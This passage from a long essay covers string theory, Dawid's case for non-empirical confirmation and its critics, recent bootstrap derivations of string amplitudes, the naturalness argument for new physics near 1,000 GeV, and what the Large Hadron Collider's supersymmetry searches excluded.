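For a while it seemed that consistency might determine the rest of the theory. By 1985 theorists had five consistent versions of string theory, and they had found ways of curling up the six extra dimensions that gave particles roughly like the known ones. In the 1990s they found strong signs that the five versions are different descriptions of a single theory. That theory has no adjustable constants, so in one sense the hope for a unique theory came true. But its equations have a great many solutions. In the early 2000s theorists estimated that the extra dimensions can be arranged in at least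 $10^{500}$ ways, each giving a universe with different particles and forces.

That number is so large that data may not help much. If physicists measured the constants of nature to a combined 100 digits, and the solutions were spread evenly over the possible values, about $10^{400}$ solutions would still match every digit. *Physics Beyond the Multiverse* (Päs, 2018) describes how some physicists now argue that all these universes exist and that we live in one of the few that allow observers. Others have called the idea "multiverse madness".

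Experimenters also cannot look for the strings directly if they are as small as most theorists expect, around $10^{-33}$ centimetres, near the Planck scale. The energy a ring collider can reach grows in proportion to its size if the magnets stay the same, so a machine like the LHC would need a circumference of about 2,500 light-years to probe that length. Some versions of the theory have larger strings, but the LHC has not detected any.

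With so little data, string theorists have relied on checks against other theories. The best known is from 1996, when Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a special kind of black hole out of objects in string theory and counted the ways its parts could be arranged. A black hole's entropy is a measure of the number of these hidden arrangements, and the count gave the same entropy as a formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived in the 1970s without using strings. The agreement between the two calculations is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with an experiment would be, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

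### The critics and Dawid's defence

Two books published in 2006 turned the complaints about string theory into a public dispute. In one, the physicist Lee Smolin blamed string theory's dominance largely on groupthink. Cabrera contrasts this with a more charitable explanation from the philosopher Richard Dawid. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called the other book *Not Even Wrong* because he thought the theory made no predictions that could be proved wrong.

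Dawid, a former string theorist, thinks a theory can deserve a good deal of trust without tests of its own predictions. His argument in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* starts with general relativity, which physicists have tested very well. Some other theory might fit all the existing data but predict a different result for the next test. Physicists still expect general relativity to pass because they know of no such theory and doubt that one exists. Dawid concludes that all scientists depend on judgements about theories nobody has thought of, and that string theorists implicitly reason the same way.

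He supports such judgements with observations about research itself. Scientists have looked hard for alternatives to string theory and found none. The theory also explains things it wasn't built to explain, such as the entropy of black holes. Earlier theories without alternatives, including those behind the Standard Model, have tended to succeed. He claims that this can make string theory fairly probable, but not that it can put it on a level with a tested theory.

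His argument from the lack of alternatives gives good evidence for string theory only if physicists would probably have found any alternatives that existed. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that string theory is the only adequate theory, in which case it is true, and an 80 per cent chance that it is one of ten equally good candidates. Its probability is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. Physicists then search for the other nine and find none. The probability rises to about 85 per cent if they had only a 5 per cent chance of missing all nine, but only to about 29 per cent if that chance was 95 per cent.

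There are reasons to doubt that it was. Dawid himself says that theories of quantum gravity are so hard that decades of intense work have not brought any of them close to completion, and that fewer physicists work on the other approaches. If Smolin is even partly right about groupthink, physicists have also had less encouragement to look for alternatives. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that social and psychological biases influence quantum gravity more than other fields, because experiments don't constrain it, and that the field already has a variety of approaches. Defenders can reply that most of the rivals attempt only a quantum theory of gravity, whereas string theory also covers matter and the other forces. The rivals are therefore incomplete as alternatives, but one of them could still be right about gravity.

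Dawid's best precedent is the Higgs boson. In Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, he argues that physicists were confident of it before 2012 because no other satisfactory explanation of particle masses was in sight. But technicolor was at least a serious attempt at one, and the calculation with W bosons gave physicists a measurement-based reason to expect something near 1,000 GeV. String theory has no comparable calculation. Henri Poincaré's theory of the ether is a less favourable precedent. Nowry (2024) applies Dawid's reasoning to it in a master's thesis and finds that the reasoning would have supported the ether about equally well, though physicists later abandoned the ether.

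In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory called loop quantum gravity, objects to the whole approach. He argues that relying too much on non-empirical evidence makes science less reliable, and that string theory is a good illustration. Dawid replies to such critics, in a passage Woit quotes in his blog post *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, that his arguments do rest on observations of how research has gone. That is fair, but these observations are a poor external check, because physicists could go on failing to find an alternative for a very long time even if string theory is false.

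Dawid also reports that many string theorists now argue that their work is worth pursuing and say less about whether the theory is true. This position is much easier to defend, and most objections to his argument do not apply to it.

### Deriving string theory from general assumptions

Since 2024 physicists have made a more direct attempt to show that strings are inevitable. Instead of asking what string theory implies, they start from general requirements and work out which amplitudes satisfy them, a method called bootstrapping. The target is usually a formula that Gabriele Veneziano found in 1968, which describes two open strings scattering off each other:

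$$A(s,t) = \frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, and the units are chosen to suit the string. The formula becomes infinite when $s$ is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these values is the squared mass of particles that are modes of vibration of the string.

All these derivations assume that probabilities add up to one and that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at constant velocity. Experiments support both assumptions at the energies they can reach. But as *Higher-Spin and Higher-Point Constraints on Stringy Amplitudes* (2026) notes, such basic requirements are not enough to single out Veneziano's formula, so every derivation has to add a further assumption.

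Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, added two assumptions. The amplitude must fall off extremely fast at high energies, and at certain values of $t$ all but a few of the particles must drop out. For example, Veneziano's formula reduces to $-1/s$ at $t = -1$, so only the massless particle remains. These assumptions give only Veneziano's formula, but the second is a peculiarity of that formula that they deliberately turned into a requirement. When they kept the second assumption but weakened the first, requiring only that the amplitude vanish at high energies, they found a family of solutions with three adjustable numbers.

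A year later, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) did without that requirement in *Strings from Almost Nothing*. They kept the fast fall-off, which they call ultrasoftness, and proved that it forces certain quantities in the amplitude to be zero at particular points. Assuming also that there are no further zeros, they derived both Veneziano's formula and the corresponding one for closed strings, which include gravitons. They acknowledge that extra zeros would not be inconsistent, and they call their result the "simplest consistent amplitude". The assumption of minimal zeros is therefore an aesthetic criterion, a preference for mathematical simplicity. Ultrasoftness is open to a different objection. Physicists already knew it as a property of strings, and Woit told Wolchover that using it to derive string theory was "sophistry". Clifford Cheung replied that anyone who dislikes the conclusion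 is free to attack the assumptions, which are all stated.

Woit's objection has less force against Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, who assumed nothing about strings. They began with point particles that have the largest possible amount of supersymmetry and no gravity, and studied how the amplitude departs from its simplest form as the energy rises. A series of coefficients $a_{0,0}, a_{1,0}, a_{2,0}, \dots$ describes the departures. Theorists had thought they could choose these freely, but collisions involving six particles turned out to tie them together. One of the relations is

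$$g^2 a_{2,0} = \tfrac{2}{5}\, a_{0,0}^2,$$

where $g$ is the strength of the basic force. String theory gives $a_{0,0} = g^2\pi^2/6$ and $a_{2,0} = g^2\pi^4/90$ in suitable units, which satisfy it exactly. When Elvang and her colleagues also required positive probabilities, the values still allowed shrank almost to a curve. They fitted the curve with a coefficient of 1.232, and the string value is 1.23213.

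Theorists choose this much supersymmetry partly as a matter of taste and partly because it makes calculations easier. Nobody has observed any supersymmetry. The derivation also needs a parity condition, a kind of mirror symmetry for some of the six-particle amplitudes. Without this condition, the relations between the coefficients disappear. The condition also excludes a known theory of point particles with the same supersymmetry, so string theory is not the only possibility without it.

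In October 2026, Huang, Wan and colleagues proved the relations in full in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* and, with some further assumptions about high energies, derived Veneziano's formula exactly. They know of no deeper reason for the parity condition. With gravity included, they found that the same approach also allows an amplitude in which infinitely many kinds of particle, with ever higher spin, share a single mass. To get the string formula, they had to assume that only finitely many spins occur at the lowest mass. Physicists have an argument for this assumption, which is that infinitely many spins at one mass would let a particle extend over unlimited distances.

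A second result from that month shows the risk of relying on close numerical agreement. Earlier calculations had suggested that Veneziano's formula gives the smallest possible value of $a_{0,0}$ once a few other coefficients are fixed. Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, came within about one part in ten thousand of that value, but then constructed two amplitudes that satisfy the same conditions and have a smaller $a_{0,0}$. Veneziano's formula gives the minimum only if the amplitude also falls off exponentially at high energies, a condition they took from a known relation between open and closed strings. Elvang's numbers were about as close to the string values, and in that case a proof followed.

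All of this work uses an approximation that leaves out the more complicated quantum processes, and it concerns universes unlike ours. In an interview that Woit quotes in *This Week's Hype*, Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival theory of quantum gravity, argued that the relevant evidence would come from four-dimensional universes without supersymmetry. She told Wolchover that space and time may fluctuate so violently at the shortest distances that it makes no sense to speak of particles scattering there. Grant Remmen, who worked on the 2024 and 2025 derivations, replied that any complete theory of quantum gravity should still predict what happens when particles collide in flat space.

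The physicist Latham Boyle doesn't think the results make it likely that string theory has to be true. He does see a hint in the way mathematicians and physicists keep arriving at it from different directions, as they do with a few other special mathematical objects. He also remarks that the laws of physics have become more beautiful as physicists have understood them better. Dirac made much the same appeal to experience in 1939. That experience comes from theories that experimenters could test, at energies far below those where strings would matter.

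## The naturalness argument and its record before the Large Hadron Collider

Consistency constraints required the Large Hadron Collider to find the Higgs boson or a substitute for it, but nothing else new. Many theorists expected more anyway, because the Standard Model on its own is unnatural. Dimopoulos, who helped construct the supersymmetric version of the Standard Model, writes in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000* (2026) that naturalness guided much of the search for a deeper theory from the late 1970s on. The case for naturalness consists of a calculation about the Higgs mass and a few earlier puzzles in which similar calculations point to new particles.

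### How naturalness became a principle

Physicists usually trace the naturalness argument to a 1971 paper by Kenneth Wilson on the strong force. Quantum effects change the masses of particles, and Wilson noted that symmetries protect most masses from large changes. Particles without spin, called scalars, lack this protection, and he remarked that nobody had found a light elementary one. The Higgs boson is the only elementary scalar in the Standard Model.

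Borrelli and Castellani (2019), in *The Practice of Naturalness*, found no principle of naturalness in Wilson's paper. Wilson was trying to predict the strength of the strong force from the form of his equations. His remark about scalars was an aside that followed from convenient assumptions about the solutions, and he treated it as a hypothesis for experiments to check. Later physicists reasoned in the opposite direction, imposing naturalness on their theories from outside. Williams (2018), in *Two Notions of Naturalness*, sees more of the later idea in Wilson. Wilson also wrote in that paper that "there is something wrong" if a physicist has to specify a parameter to 1 per cent to get a result to 50 per cent. But Williams agrees that nobody stated the concept of naturalness explicitly until the end of the decade.

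Theorists then proposed three definitions of naturalness within about two years. Leonard Susskind required in 1979 that a theory's observable properties be stable against tiny changes in its fundamental parameters. Gerard 't Hooft defined naturalness in terms of symmetry in a lecture that summer, published as *Naturalness, chiral symmetry, and spontaneous chiral symmetry breaking* (1980). Martinus Veltman required that quantum corrections to a quantity be no larger than its measured value. In *The infrared-ultraviolet connection* (1981), he concluded that either something new happens at energies around 1,000 GeV or the masses of the known particles satisfy a special formula. Borrelli and Castellani find these definitions largely incompatible, but note that hardly anyone minded because theorists could choose whichever favoured their own model.

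't Hooft called his version a "dogma". It allows a parameter to be very small only if setting it to zero would give the theory more symmetry. The electron's mass passes this test. If it were zero, left-handed and right-handed electrons would be independent of each other, which is an extra symmetry. Quantum effects respect this symmetry, so they cannot give a massless electron a mass, and their correction to a small mass has to be proportional to the mass itself:

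$$\delta m_e = \frac{3\alpha}{2\pi}\, m_e \ln\frac{\Lambda}{m_e}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is about 1/137, and $\Lambda$ is the cut-off, the highest energy at which the theory applies (not the cosmological constant, which has the same symbol). Even if the cut-off is at the Planck scale, the correction is only about 18 per cent of the electron's mass.

The Higgs boson fails the test because it has no spin. Gian Giudice, a theorist at CERN, explains why in *Naturally Speaking* (2008). A massless particle with spin has fewer independent states than a massive one. Light, for example, can vibrate in two directions, while a massive particle of the same spin has three states. For particles with spin, zero mass therefore has its own symmetry. A particle without spin has one state whether or not it has mass, so the Standard Model gains no symmetry when the Higgs mass is zero.

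### The Higgs mass in numbers

The Standard Model gives the energy of the Higgs field $H$ as $m^2|H|^2 + \lambda|H|^4$, where $m^2$ is the mass parameter. In this convention the square of the physical mass is $-2m^2$, so a Higgs boson of 125 GeV means that $m^2$ is about −7,800 GeV². The largest quantum correction comes from the top quark, the heaviest known particle. It is the first term of a formula in Branahl (2024), *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass*:

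$$\delta m^2 = -\frac{3y_t^2}{8\pi^2}\,\Lambda^2,$$

where $y_t$, the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field, is very close to 1. Unlike the electron's correction, this one grows with the square of the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Size of the correction | Compared with the measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GeV | 38,000 GeV² | about 5 times |
| 10,000 GeV | 3.8 million GeV² | about 500 times |
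| Planck scale | 5.7 × 10³⁶ GeV² | about 7 × 10³² times |

Giudice gives the correction to the square of the physical mass. That correction is twice as large, but the measured value also doubles, so the ratios stay the same.

Experiments can measure only the sum of the correction and a starting value that theorists are free to choose. With a cut-off of 10,000 GeV, a starting value of 3,792,200 GeV² and a correction of −3,800,000 GeV² add up to the measured value. With a cut-off at the Planck scale, the two numbers have to agree to about 32 digits. Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip a millimetre wide. He grants that such a cancellation is logically possible but finds it "disturbingly contrived".

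Veltman's formula offered a possible solution. The W, Z and Higgs bosons contribute corrections of the opposite sign, which would cancel the top quark's if the Higgs mass were between about 200 and 300 GeV, but the measured mass is too low. Giudice also pointed out that the cancellation would not have been enough, since unknown particles near the cut-off would add corrections of the same size.

If particles much heavier than the Higgs boson exist and interact with it, they shift its mass parameter by an amount that grows with the square of their own masses. This effect does not depend on the method of calculation, so it remains even if the cut-off is only a mathematical device, as a sceptic might argue. In a method called dimensional regularisation, the terms proportional to $\Lambda^2$ never appear. Dimopoulos recalls that in about 1979 Steven Weinberg sent a few friends a preprint arguing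 that this method removed the problem, then saw the flaw and asked them to tear up their copies.

The argument is therefore strongest for someone who already believes in such particles. Grand unified theories, such as the SU(5) theory of 1974, contain them at around 10¹⁵ GeV. If there are none between the Higgs boson and the Planck scale, the problem depends on what quantum gravity does, which nobody knows. *The Mass of the Higgs Particle* (Wetterich, 1987) argued that the small ratio of the weak force's energy scale to the Planck scale is as natural as the even smaller ratio for the electron's mass.

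### How supersymmetry restores naturalness

Supersymmetry gives the top quark two scalar partners, one for each handedness. Scalars contribute corrections of the opposite sign to the top quark's, and the symmetry fixes how strongly they interact with the Higgs field. The terms that grow with the square of the cut-off cancel exactly:

$$-\frac{3y_t^2}{8\pi^2}\Lambda^2 + \frac{3y_t^2}{8\pi^2}\Lambda^2 = 0.$$

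Dimopoulos gives a more general reason for the cancellation. Supersymmetry also gives the Higgs boson a partner with spin, the Higgsino, and makes their masses equal. A symmetry can protect the Higgsino's mass as it does the electron's, so the Higgs boson's mass is protected too.

If supersymmetry were exact, every partner would have the same mass as the known particle, and experimenters would have found the partners long ago. They have to be heavier, and the cancellation is then incomplete. For top partners of mass $\tilde m$, what remains is roughly

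$$\delta m^2 \approx -\frac{3y_t^2}{4\pi^2}\,\tilde m^2 \ln\frac{\Lambda}{\tilde m},$$

where $\Lambda$ is now the energy at which the partners get their extra mass. Suppose this is 100,000 GeV. Partners of 200 GeV then leave a correction about 2.4 times the measured value, which hardly needs explaining. Partners of 1,000 GeV leave one about 45 times the measured value. As Hossenfelder points out, the naturalness problem therefore returns if the partners are much heavier than the Higgs boson. That is why supersymmetry's supporters expected to find them soon.

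*Particle physics* (2025), a physicist's personal survey of the subject, calls this solution absurd. Supersymmetry introduces a new energy scale, which sets the partners' masses, and physicists must then explain why that scale is also so far below the Planck scale. The objection is fair if every small number needs an explanation. By 't Hooft's criterion, however, the new scale is allowed to be small, because setting it to zero makes supersymmetry exact. Quantum effects will then not make it large, although theorists still need a mechanism that makes it small to begin with.

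### Measuring fine-tuning

To say how heavy the partners could be, physicists needed a measure of fine-tuning. Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice supplied the most influential one in 1988. They treated the mass of the Z boson, $M_Z$, which depends on the same mass parameter, as a function of the theory's underlying parameters $a_i$ and calculated

$$\Delta = \max_i \left|\frac{a_i}{M_Z^2}\frac{\partial M_Z^2}{\partial a_i}\right|.$$

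$\Delta$ is the percentage change in $M_Z^2$ when the most sensitive parameter changes by 1 per cent. For example, if $M_Z^2 = a - b$, with $a = 10$ and $b = 9$ in some units, raising $a$ by 1 per cent raises $M_Z^2$ from 1 to 1.1, so $\Delta$ is 10. Physicists call this 10 per cent tuning, and a $\Delta$ of 100 is 1 per cent tuning.

Barbieri and Giudice called a theory natural if $\Delta$ was below 10. From this they predicted that the lightest supersymmetric particle would have a mass of around 100 to 200 GeV, perhaps within reach of LEP, CERN's previous collider. LEP started in 1989 and found no supersymmetric particles. In 1995 Greg Anderson and Diego Castaño proposed a looser standard that allowed heavier partners. They required only that observable properties not be "unusually unstable", whereas Susskind had required them to be stable.

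They had a sound technical reason for this, although it looks like changing the criterion to avoid an unwelcome result. If $M_Z^2$ were proportional to $a^{20}$, $\Delta$ would be 20 for every value of $a$, although no value would need careful adjustment. They therefore divided $\Delta$ by its average over a range of parameters. The episode still shows how little the principle itself rules out, because it does not specify how much tuning is too much. Giudice reported that by 2008 supersymmetric models could pass the experimental tests only with tuning of a few per cent, and that much the same was true of every known alternative.

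### Successes and failures

Giudice's account begins with three cases in which a cut-off argument gives the right answer. The oldest concerns the electron. If the electron were a small ball of charge, the energy of its electric field would grow as the ball got smaller. Below a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus, this energy would exceed the electron's rest energy $m_e c^2$. Either some other contribution cancels the excess or new physics appears at about that distance. The new physics was the positron, the electron's antiparticle. In a theory that includes the positron, the correction to the electron's mass grows only with the logarithm of the cut-off, as in the formula for $\delta m_e$.

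Another case concerns pions, particles made of a quark and an antiquark. Charged pions are slightly heavier than neutral ones, and a theory that treats pions as elementary gives the difference as

$$M_{\pi^+}^2 - M_{\pi^0}^2 = \frac{3\alpha}{4\pi}\Lambda^2.$$

The measured difference between the squared masses of the charged and neutral pions is (0.0355 GeV)², so the effective theory of pions has to break down at some energy below 0.85 GeV. The rho meson, with a mass of 0.77 GeV, appears just below that limit.

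The charm quark is the most impressive case. A neutral kaon, a particle containing a strange quark or its antiquark, can turn into its own antiparticle through the weak force. This produces two mixtures with slightly different masses, and the difference is about 7 parts in 10¹⁵. With only the three quarks that physicists knew about in 1970, the calculated difference was

$$\frac{\Delta M_K}{M_K} = \frac{G_F^2 f_K^2 \sin^2\theta_c}{6\pi^2}\,\Lambda^2,$$

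where $f_K$ and $\theta_c$ are quantities that physicists had obtained from particle decays. The result matches the measurement only if $\Lambda$ is about 2 GeV. Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had proposed in 1970 that a fourth quark would cancel most of such effects. What is left over depends on the new quark's mass, so Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee could estimate that mass before anyone had found the particle. It turned out to be about 1.2 GeV. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025), a history of the Standard Model, calls charm probably its most "extravagant" prediction, because it implied a whole new set of particles.

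Hossenfelder counts only charm as a prediction. Physicists recognised the other two as naturalness problems only after they knew the solutions. Giudice counts all three as cases in which nature respects the criterion, but he says that only the charm argument was made in advance. They agree about the history but disagree about how much a retrospective success should count. Such a success is some evidence about nature, but people are more likely to remember the puzzles that fit. Even charm is a slightly awkward example, because nobody had yet stated the principle in 1974. According to *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025), physicists extended it to charm and the kaons in retrospect.

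The cosmological constant is the naturalness argument's worst failure. It measures the energy of empty space, which astronomical observations put at an energy scale of about 3 × 10⁻³ electronvolts. Quantum corrections to it grow with the cut-off, so by the reasoning that worked for charm, existing theories of particle physics should break down at about that energy, but they still work at energies more than a hundred trillion times higher. Supersymmetry could have cancelled the corrections only if it were nearly exact down to the same energy, which it clearly isn't.

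This failure was more damaging because a rival explanation succeeded. In 1987 Weinberg supposed that there are many universes with different cosmological constants. Galaxies, and therefore observers, could form only where the constant was small. After a conversation about the idea, Dimopoulos thought Weinberg had "lost his marbles". He changed his mind after astronomers found a value in 1998 that fitted calculations based on Weinberg's idea. In 2004 he and Nima Arkani-Hamed proposed Split Supersymmetry, which leaves the Higgs mass finely tuned and explains that mass in a similar way.

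The strong CP problem is a less clear failure. The equations of the strong force allow a term, with coefficient $\theta$, that would make the force treat matter and antimatter differently. Experiments show that $\theta$ is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰. Such a small value violates 't Hooft's criterion, because setting $\theta$ to zero adds no symmetry to the Standard Model, where the weak force already treats matter and antimatter differently. Theorists proposed a natural solution that implied a new particle, the axion. Experiments ruled out the original version, and theorists then revised the theory so that the axion would be harder to detect. Hossenfelder counts the strong CP problem as a failure of naturalness, while *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) lists it as an open puzzle. The second description seems fairer, because physicists may yet find an axion.

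Supersymmetry also had a success that kept many theorists confident. In 1981 Dimopoulos and his colleagues calculated how superpartners with masses near that of the W boson would affect grand unification. They predicted a weak mixing angle about 10 per cent higher than the value predicted without supersymmetry, and the data then favoured the lower value. Ten years later, far more precise measurements agreed with the higher one. The strengths of the three forces, extrapolated to high energies, met to within a few per cent at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV. Dimopoulos writes that it was very tempting to take this as confirmation, and that many physicists did. Although the result was good evidence for supersymmetry, it did little to support naturalness, because Split Supersymmetry reproduces it without a natural Higgs mass.

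### The objection from probability

A cancellation to 32 digits seems like an incredible coincidence to most people. Hossenfelder's main objection is that calling it a coincidence is a claim about probability, and nobody knows the probability distribution that nature's parameters are supposed to come from. Astronomers can say how unusual the solar system is because they have observed many other planetary systems, but physicists have only one set of laws to observe.

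The choice of distribution can greatly change how unlikely a small parameter appears. Suppose a parameter could lie anywhere between 10⁻³² and 1. If equal intervals are equally likely, the chance of a value below 10⁻³⁰ is about 1 in 10³⁰. If every factor of ten is equally likely, it is 1 in 16. Physicists usually assume a distribution with a width of about 1, which Hossenfelder calls circular because it assumes that numbers near 1 are typical. Rejecting a narrower distribution as unnatural would require a probability for each distribution, and then a probability for those probabilities. Anderson and Castaño admitted in 1995 that their choice of distribution was partly arbitrary.

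Most ancient Greek astronomers made a mistake of this kind when they concluded that the Earth stood still. If it moved round the Sun, the stars would appear to shift during the year unless they were enormously farther away than the planets. No one could see a shift, and such distances seemed unreasonable. Wilson used this example in *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory* (2004) to withdraw his 1971 remark about scalars. He now thought that calling light scalars unnatural "makes no sense", since unexpectedly large and small numbers had appeared in physics many times before.

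Some defenders accept that naturalness needs a distribution over nature's parameters. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) says that naturalness is useless unless the parameters really do come from such a distribution, and then assumes that they do. They could if there are many universes, but physicists would still have to work out how often each value occurs.

Williams's reply doesn't need probabilities. He reads naturalness as the autonomy of scales, meaning that low-energy physics doesn't depend on the details at high energies. 't Hooft appealed to experience with solids, whose properties don't depend on a precise balance among their atoms' properties. Susskind set aside the "subjective esthetic argument" before giving his definition. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) also treats this version as stronger than the one about unlikely numbers.

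However, physicists already have all the independence between scales that their calculations require. They can work out the Moon's orbit without knowing what its electrons are doing, and Hossenfelder notes that this independence does not require a natural Higgs mass. Under the theorems that let physicists ignore heavy particles at low energies, those particles can still change the low-energy parameters by any amount. Williams concedes this and says that unnatural theories violate the "spirit, though not the letter" of the usual relation between scales. His reply gives naturalness a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that an unnatural theory is likely to be false. To argue that it is, physicists have to rely on past cases such as charm.

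Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, avoids much of this dispute by defining the problem differently. He thinks the problem is that physicists lack an explanation of what the Higgs boson is, and that they cannot make progress on the field's major questions without one. That is a good reason to look for a deeper theory, even for someone who doubts the probability argument. But it gives less guidance about where to look, because an explanation need not involve new particles near 1,000 GeV.

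### Whether naturalness is aesthetic

Dimopoulos says that naturalness was "not merely an aesthetic preference", while Hossenfelder concludes that arguments from naturalness are "merely aesthetic criteria" unless someone specifies a distribution. Part of their disagreement is about which version of naturalness they mean. The wish for numbers close to 1 is mostly a matter of taste. Branahl takes a similar view of 't Hooft's demand for a symmetry, but sees the autonomy of scales as a matter of physics. In the strong CP problem, a tiny $\theta$ violates 't Hooft's criterion but not the autonomy of scales, since physics at high energies hardly affects $\theta$.

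Physicists can calculate how sensitive the Higgs mass is to heavy particles, and they can agree on the answer even if their tastes differ. The preference for theories without this sensitivity is still aesthetic, but some evidence supports it, much like the tastes in McAllister's aesthetic induction. That evidence comes from energies below about 2 GeV, and theorists were applying the preference at 1,000 GeV. They also knew that the same reasoning had failed for the cosmological constant.

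Naturalness did at least lead to a definite expectation. Giudice wrote in 2008 that the criterion would fail if the Large Hadron Collider found no new phenomena linked to energies around 1,000 GeV.

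## What the Large Hadron Collider found

The Large Hadron Collider has found the Higgs boson but no other new elementary particle. Many theorists had expected others, and had predicted roughly which ones and how heavy they would be. The collider therefore tested naturalness as a guide to research, as well as the particular theories physicists had built with it.

### What theorists expected

Giudice (2013) calculated in *Naturalness after LHC8* that the quantum corrections to the squared Higgs mass equal its measured value when the cut-off is about 500 GeV. He called the largest acceptable cut-off "a matter of subjective judgement", but theorists commonly expected something new below 1,000 GeV. In supersymmetry, they expected above all top squarks, the partners of the top quark, and gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force. Gluinos matter because their quantum effects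 make the top squarks heavier. Both interact through the strong force, so colliding protons should produce them more often than other partners of the same mass.

No other argument gave physicists such a definite target. Dark matter and the missing antimatter are also reasons to expect new physics, but Giudice pointed out that nobody could tie either to an energy the collider was bound to reach.

Dark matter did, however, seem to point to similar masses. In most versions of supersymmetry the lightest partner cannot decay. It is usually a neutralino, an electrically neutral mixture of the partners of the Higgs boson and of the carriers of the electromagnetic and weak forces. Neutralinos would have been common in the early universe and would have destroyed each other in pairs until space had expanded so much that they rarely met. To leave the amount of dark matter that astronomers observe, they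 must have annihilated at a rate of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ GeV⁻², in particle physicists' units. A crude estimate of the rate for a particle of mass $m$ that feels the weak force is $\alpha_w^2/m^2$, where $\alpha_w$ is about 1/30. Setting the two equal gives

$$m \approx \frac{1/30}{\sqrt{2\times 10^{-9}\ \text{GeV}^{-2}}} \approx 750\ \text{GeV}.$$

This calculation does not use the Higgs mass, yet its answer is close to the energy expected from naturalness. Physicists called the coincidence the WIMP miracle, after "weakly interacting massive particle". It was a fair reason to be more confident in supersymmetry, although the estimate is so rough that much lighter particles, or ones several times heavier, would also fit.

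### The wagers

Some physicists bet on the outcome, and their bets are a better record of what they believed than their later recollections would be. In 2000, participants at a meeting in Copenhagen bet on whether the collider would discover supersymmetry before 2010. The collider was late, and in 2011 those who had bet against a discovery agreed to allow another five years, according to the Copenhagen academy that hosted the settlement (NBIA, 2016). Participants could change sides, but few did.

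The supersymmetry bet ended on 22 August 2016. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that 20 physicists had signed "Yes" in 2011 and 24 had signed "No", and that each loser owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100. In a separate bet in 2009, Frank Wilczek had wagered $1,000 with the theorist Garrett Lisi that the collider would detect a supersymmetric particle by July 2015. They extended the deadline by a year, and Wilczek conceded on 17 August 2016, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016).

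More than half of the signers of the Copenhagen bet wagered against supersymmetry, including Gerard 't Hooft, whose "dogma" had helped define naturalness. This is evidence against the view that the whole field was sure of supersymmetry, but the signers chose themselves, so they may not represent theorists in general. The stakes were also roughly even, so a bet shows only whether the signer thought a discovery more likely than not. A physicist who gave supersymmetry a 40 per cent chance should have signed "No" and could still sensibly have spent years working on it.

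Not all the losers changed their minds. David Gross, a Nobel laureate who had lost another bet on supersymmetry, said at the settlement that he would keep believing in it, but he told the young people in the audience not to follow their elders.

### How a search excludes a mass

Two large experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have done most of the searching. In the standard case, a collision produces two supersymmetric particles, which decay into known particles and two neutralinos that escape undetected. Since the colliding protons have almost no sideways momentum, the sideways momenta of all the outgoing particles should add up to about zero. A large imbalance among the detected particles suggests that something invisible has escaped.

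Neutrinos cause the same imbalance, so experimenters have to estimate how many such events ordinary processes would produce. They choose signal regions, which are combinations of features that would be common in events with the new particles and are rare in other events. They estimate the background of ordinary events from control regions, where the new particles would barely change the count, and then compare the prediction with the count in the signal regions. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2025) describes one search for top squarks that required an electron or muon, jets (sprays of other particles), and in one category an imbalance above 230 GeV.

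For each possible mass, theorists can calculate how many signal events the experiment should have recorded:

$$N = \sigma \times L \times \varepsilon.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how readily protons produce the particle, $L$ is the amount of data, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of events that pass the selection. Suppose $N$ is 3 for some mass, there is no background, and the experimenters see no events. If a particle of that mass existed, the chance of seeing no events would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent, so they exclude that mass at 95 per cent confidence. Real searches have backgrounds and need a more elaborate calculation, but the logic is the same. Because $\sigma$ falls steeply as the mass rises, above some mass the experiment cannot exclude the particle.

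The limits also depend on how the particle decays. Experimenters usually quote them for simplified models, in which only two or three new particles are light enough to matter and these particles decay in a fixed way. Sekmen (2025) explains in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* that using simplified models makes results easier to reuse, but that each model covers only a small part of the possibilities.

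After the first run, the limits were 1,300 to 1,400 GeV for gluinos and 600 to 700 GeV for top squarks. In 2015 the collision energy rose from 8,000 to 13,000 GeV, which Sekmen says made the expected production rate of 800 GeV top squark pairs about four times as high. By 2017 the limits were about 2,000 GeV for gluinos and 1,000 GeV for top squarks. They have risen more slowly since, because more data at nearly the same energy extend the search to only slightly higher masses. The ATLAS limits that Greco presented in 2025 depend heavily on the assumptions used to set them.

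| Particle | Excluded up to | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 2,250 GeV | Decays involve the partners of the tau lepton and its neutrino; the neutralino is much lighter |
| Top squark | 1,230 GeV | Each decays to a top quark and a massless neutralino |
| Top squark | 900 GeV | Each decays to a charm quark and a massless neutralino |
| Top squark | 800 GeV | Decays to top and charm quarks are equally likely; the neutralino is massless |

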